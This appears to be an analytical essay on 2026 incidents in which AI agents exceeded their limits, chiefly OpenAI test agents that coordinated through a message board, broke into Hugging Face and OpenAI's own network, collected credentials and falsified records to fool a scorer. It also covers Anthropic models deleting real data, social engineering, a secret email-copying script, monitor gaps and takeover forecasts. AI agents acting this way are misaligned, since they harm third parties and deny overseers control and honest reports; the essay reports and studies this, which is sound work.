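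AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages, although the published explanations do not connect the Microsoft bug, the FAA's router or the JPMorgan bug to a repair prompted by AI. Senator Mark Warner said that AI can now find weaknesses in enormous numbers of systems, which puts companies under pressure to repair them all at once. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) summarises a report in *The Guardian* that experts think rushed repairs raise the risk of accidental failures. This is plausible, and AI could make infrastructure less reliable in this way without controlling any of it.

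The ordinary explanations are the best supported, though most come from the organisations that failed, and Microsoft called its own report preliminary. A failure caused by an AI agent might look much the same at first. If an agent changed a router's settings through a technician's account, the logs would show only that the technician had changed them. CISA and its partners advise companies to give every AI system its own identity in the logs, separate from any person's, which would help investigators trace the actions of an AI system the company had installed. If an intruder had used a stolen account, investigators would still have to ask the technician whether she had made the change.

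## Agents that exceeded their limits in 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers without being instructed to, and then took over part of OpenAI's own network. In February, Bengio and colleagues had concluded that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities for a full loss of control, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely one was. Nobody has traced the November outages to an AI agent.

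A United Nations scientific panel published its first report in September. According to Hindustan Times, it described loss of control as a practical threshold, the point at which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It is hard to say whether the July events meet that definition, because the company could have stopped its agents if it had known what they were doing.

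Experts still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of catastrophic misalignment may be zero.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. In early July, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. In each exercise, an agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

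*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

On 8 July an agent that was stuck on an impossible exercise found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them, and asked for help. OpenAI later allowed METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. About 95% of the agents involved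 in the attack ran on the same internal research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise without doing it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent most of the next few days looking for ways to make their cheating appear legitimate. On 11 July about 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

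OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained the flag. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and received full marks, so the attack gained them nothing.

Some agents then targeted OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to a group of research computers. A security alert on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, prompted an investigation, and OpenAI began to stop the tests that day.

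### How serious the incidents were

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all from security tests in which its models had internet access by mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a stranger's personal information after trying and failing to abort. Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company, but it found a real one with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed.

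In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 actions in which models used social engineering (manipulating people to gain access or information). Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME agent saw it try to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation.

OpenAI disclosed another case on 18 November. A few weeks earlier, an agent had lost its working context in a reset and then written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the cause was training that teaches models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. If so, a safety measure caused a new fault, as Perrow would have expected.

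Stix and colleagues' three degrees of loss of control give a rough measure of severity:

| Incident | Degree | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in July | Deviation | Little economic damage, and two companies cut the agents off, though OpenAI noticed late |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Deviation | Real people and companies suffered, but on a small scale |
| Social engineering in the UK tests | Deviation at most | Hindustan Times reports no resulting damage |
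| ROME's attempts at mining | Deviation at most | The reported behaviour consisted of attempts |
| OpenAI's email scripts | Near miss | The agent never ran them |

None of these incidents cost anywhere near $1.4 billion, the threshold for bounded loss of control. The July attack is still in a different class because it involved hundreds of agents and went on for days without OpenAI's security staff knowing, which a scale based on cost does not measure. If agents with the same freedom had been deleting data instead of looking for a scorer, the cost could have been far higher before anyone raised the alarm.

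The number of incidents is harder to interpret than their severity. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above its previous peak of 10.5 in March. If both figures cover 30 days, that is about 339 incidents against 315, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, which gave people a reason to look for similar cases. The centre also evidently uses "loss of control" much more loosely than Stix and colleagues do.

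### Loss of control or lax security?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the July events a "significant loss of control" because the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. Others blame OpenAI. Vishal Misra of Columbia University says in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026) that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and communicated because training had rewarded them for it. He also says that security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, considers the attack a case of negligence.

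OpenAI's findings largely support Misra's account of the cause. During one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly cheated by probing their surroundings, and the training reinforced this. OpenAI also trains some models to work in groups, and believes the habit of working together carried over to agents meant to work alone. The company had not applied the safeguards it uses in its public products.

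But this explanation is compatible with misalignment. The instructions for ExploitGym said that only the specified weakness counted, and the agents went to great lengths to get around that rule. They were pursuing something their developers did not intend, which badly designed rewards can cause. The disagreement is over whether such agents would behave similarly when the task is reasonable and the security is good.

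The investigators looked for motives in the agents' chains of thought, the text that a model produces as it works through a problem. According to a summary of the investigation by Greenblatt (2026), the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some joined to get solutions to their own exercises, and others to gain shared access that might be useful to the group. The agents falsified parts of their records to fool the automated scorer, but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

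According to Wijk and colleagues, transcripts show that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway. More than 90% of the 533 agents they counted as active on the board at the time took part. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. Fortune added that the models may not even have regarded the work as cheating, but the transcripts are evidence against that.

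A few agents refused, and some argued against particular tactics. Another agent held back because its task did not cover damage to real infrastructure, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. In a bank, an agent that accepted another agent's word as approval could bypass a rule that requires a person to sign off large payments.

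Some of the agents' behaviour resembles instrumental convergence. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own exercises and collected access and credentials because the group might need them. That goes further than the power-seeking in earlier laboratory tests. However, the agents mostly collected these to get a better score, and nothing in the investigators' findings suggests that the agents were trying to gain lasting influence over anyone.

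Evidence about motives is also limited. A model's chain of thought does not always reveal what drives its behaviour. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to do much of the reading.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

If lax security and impossible tasks explain the attack, removing those conditions should prevent similar ones. OpenAI later tested part of this explanation by giving the model the same exercises with the software and instructions from the public version of ChatGPT. The model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under this setup.

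That strongly supports Misra's side, but a hundredfold drop may not be enough when a company runs very many agents. If, without safeguards, one agent in 20 would attack outside systems, then 1,000 out of 20,000 agents would do so. A hundredfold drop would still leave ten, and in July one agent's request for help was enough to start the message board.

Researchers could also test agents using only exercises they can solve. If the agents still gathered credentials and broke into other systems, impossible tasks could not be the main cause. The 93% figure suggests that most agents would not do this. However, a bank or government office will sometimes give an agent an impossible task without realising it.

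Agents' reactions to being stopped would be even more informative. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents noted that it no longer worked and waited. One considered making a new credential but noted that it lacked access to the system it needed. This is only slightly encouraging, because it comes from a handful of cases and at least one agent may have waited only because it had no other option. The investigators' remit also ended on 13 July, so it left out the six days in which agents penetrated further into OpenAI's network. If the agents' reasoning from those days was still about the scorer, the narrower explanation would be much more plausible, but if they were trying to keep running after OpenAI wanted them to stop, Russell's description would be hard to dispute.

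The remit also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

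*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate the explanations. It scores a model on misaligned motives, capability to do harm and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplies the three scores. Across 13 models, the product correlated at 0.84 with how often each model failed in simulated scenarios. Some correlation was likely because a failure meant completing a harmful objective and getting past a monitor, which is close to what the scores measure. But models with similar capabilities, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed at very different rates, so capability alone does not explain the risk.

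Multiplying the scores also shows how both sides can be right about July. Suppose a model scores 0.8 for capability, 0.3 for motive and 0.1 for evading monitors, for a total of 0.024. If nobody is monitoring the model, the evasion score is effectively 1 and the total rises to 0.24. In this example, OpenAI's decision to run the test without its usual monitors could increase the risk tenfold, but the total would still be zero if the motive score were zero.

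Russell thinks similar events "could easily occur in financial markets". An unreachable target, such as earning 20% a year in a market returning 5%, could similarly give a fund's agents a reason to look for confidential information. A live trading agent should at least have the safeguards that OpenAI left off, and almost no financial firm yet gives agents broad autonomy. Several US banks are reportedly restricting what their agents can access and reviewing how to stop them. They would need to notice a problem far sooner than OpenAI did, because the trades would settle long before an alert that came a week later.

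### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm as misaligned as the one in July, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months such agents might be able to seize "the entire internet" by building a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller), at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

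The forecast is about what agents could do between March and September 2027, and Amodei gave no probability that they would do it. Damage of $100 billion would be about 70 times the threshold for bounded loss of control.

Security specialists were mostly sceptical about the scale Amodei predicted. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify, who thinks it would be nearly impossible to take over the whole internet because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel objects that such predictions leave out the steps from the idea to reality. Sabin also points out that Amodei seems to have extrapolated from a test in which OpenAI had switched off its safety classifiers.

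The strongest objection is about computing power. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says that an ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, while an AI swarm needs models and the computers to run them. John Thickstun of Cornell University adds that few places in the world could host the most capable models. If each agent cost $10 an hour to run, 1,200 of them would cost about $290,000 a day. OpenAI was paying for the computing in the July attack, and could end the attack by stopping its own tests.

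Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, thinks agents could get around this by renting or stealing computing power where the original developer could not switch them off. They might not need much, because they could find the weaknesses and then leave simple malicious software on the hijacked machines that would keep running without an AI model. Cutting off the agents would then leave a conventional botnet, though defenders have long experience with those.

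A swarm could also do great damage without controlling most of the internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel says agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. In 2024 a single faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world.

An attack through a few suppliers that causes several billion dollars in damage is therefore much more plausible than a takeover of the internet. If it was hard to contain, it would already meet Stix and colleagues' threshold for bounded loss of control. Whether it gave AI systems lasting influence would depend on how quickly people could clean the affected machines or manage without them.

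Amodei called for slower development but not a general halt. He wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, common standards among companies in democracies and, if possible, international agreement. He also wants democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as they can, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. That aim suits Anthropic commercially, which is a reason to examine the forecast carefully. But he also admitted that similar, less severe incidents had happened at his company.

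### The pauses, and the warnings before them

Developers stopped some of their work. After the July attack, OpenAI restricted access to the research model and paused reinforcement learning on models it intended to release. It was still holding back its largest planned training run on 26 August and restarted it two days later. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

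On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past network restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for public release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

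These decisions are evidence that a company can stop despite competition. OpenAI says its August measures brought significant costs and delays. Christiano had worried that society might never see a medium-sized failure alarming enough to make people act, but this one led two leading companies to act within weeks. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calls it "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence and thinks it might be the last such warning.

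Stopping the models was also unusually easy, because no customer relied on the research model or GPT-6.1 Astra, and both ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off. A bank that had used a model to run its payments for ten years would need another way to pay people on the day it stopped the model.

OpenAI was much worse at noticing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. An agent had left the first message for other agents on 12 May, almost ten weeks before the July alert. In late May, one internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the leaders who handled it did not know about the board or understand its importance. They fixed the immediate fault, erased the messages without realising what they were,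 and restarted the tests within days. The Ohio utility's computer staff had made a similar mistake before the 2003 blackout.

OpenAI already had software that monitors chains of thought, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. It made that estimate after studying the incident, so the software may do less well against new kinds of behaviour. Under a new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

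Governments have focused on the release of AI systems. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway called for mandatory tests before release and a legal ban on selling systems that fail them. Such a law would not have applied to the model behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it.
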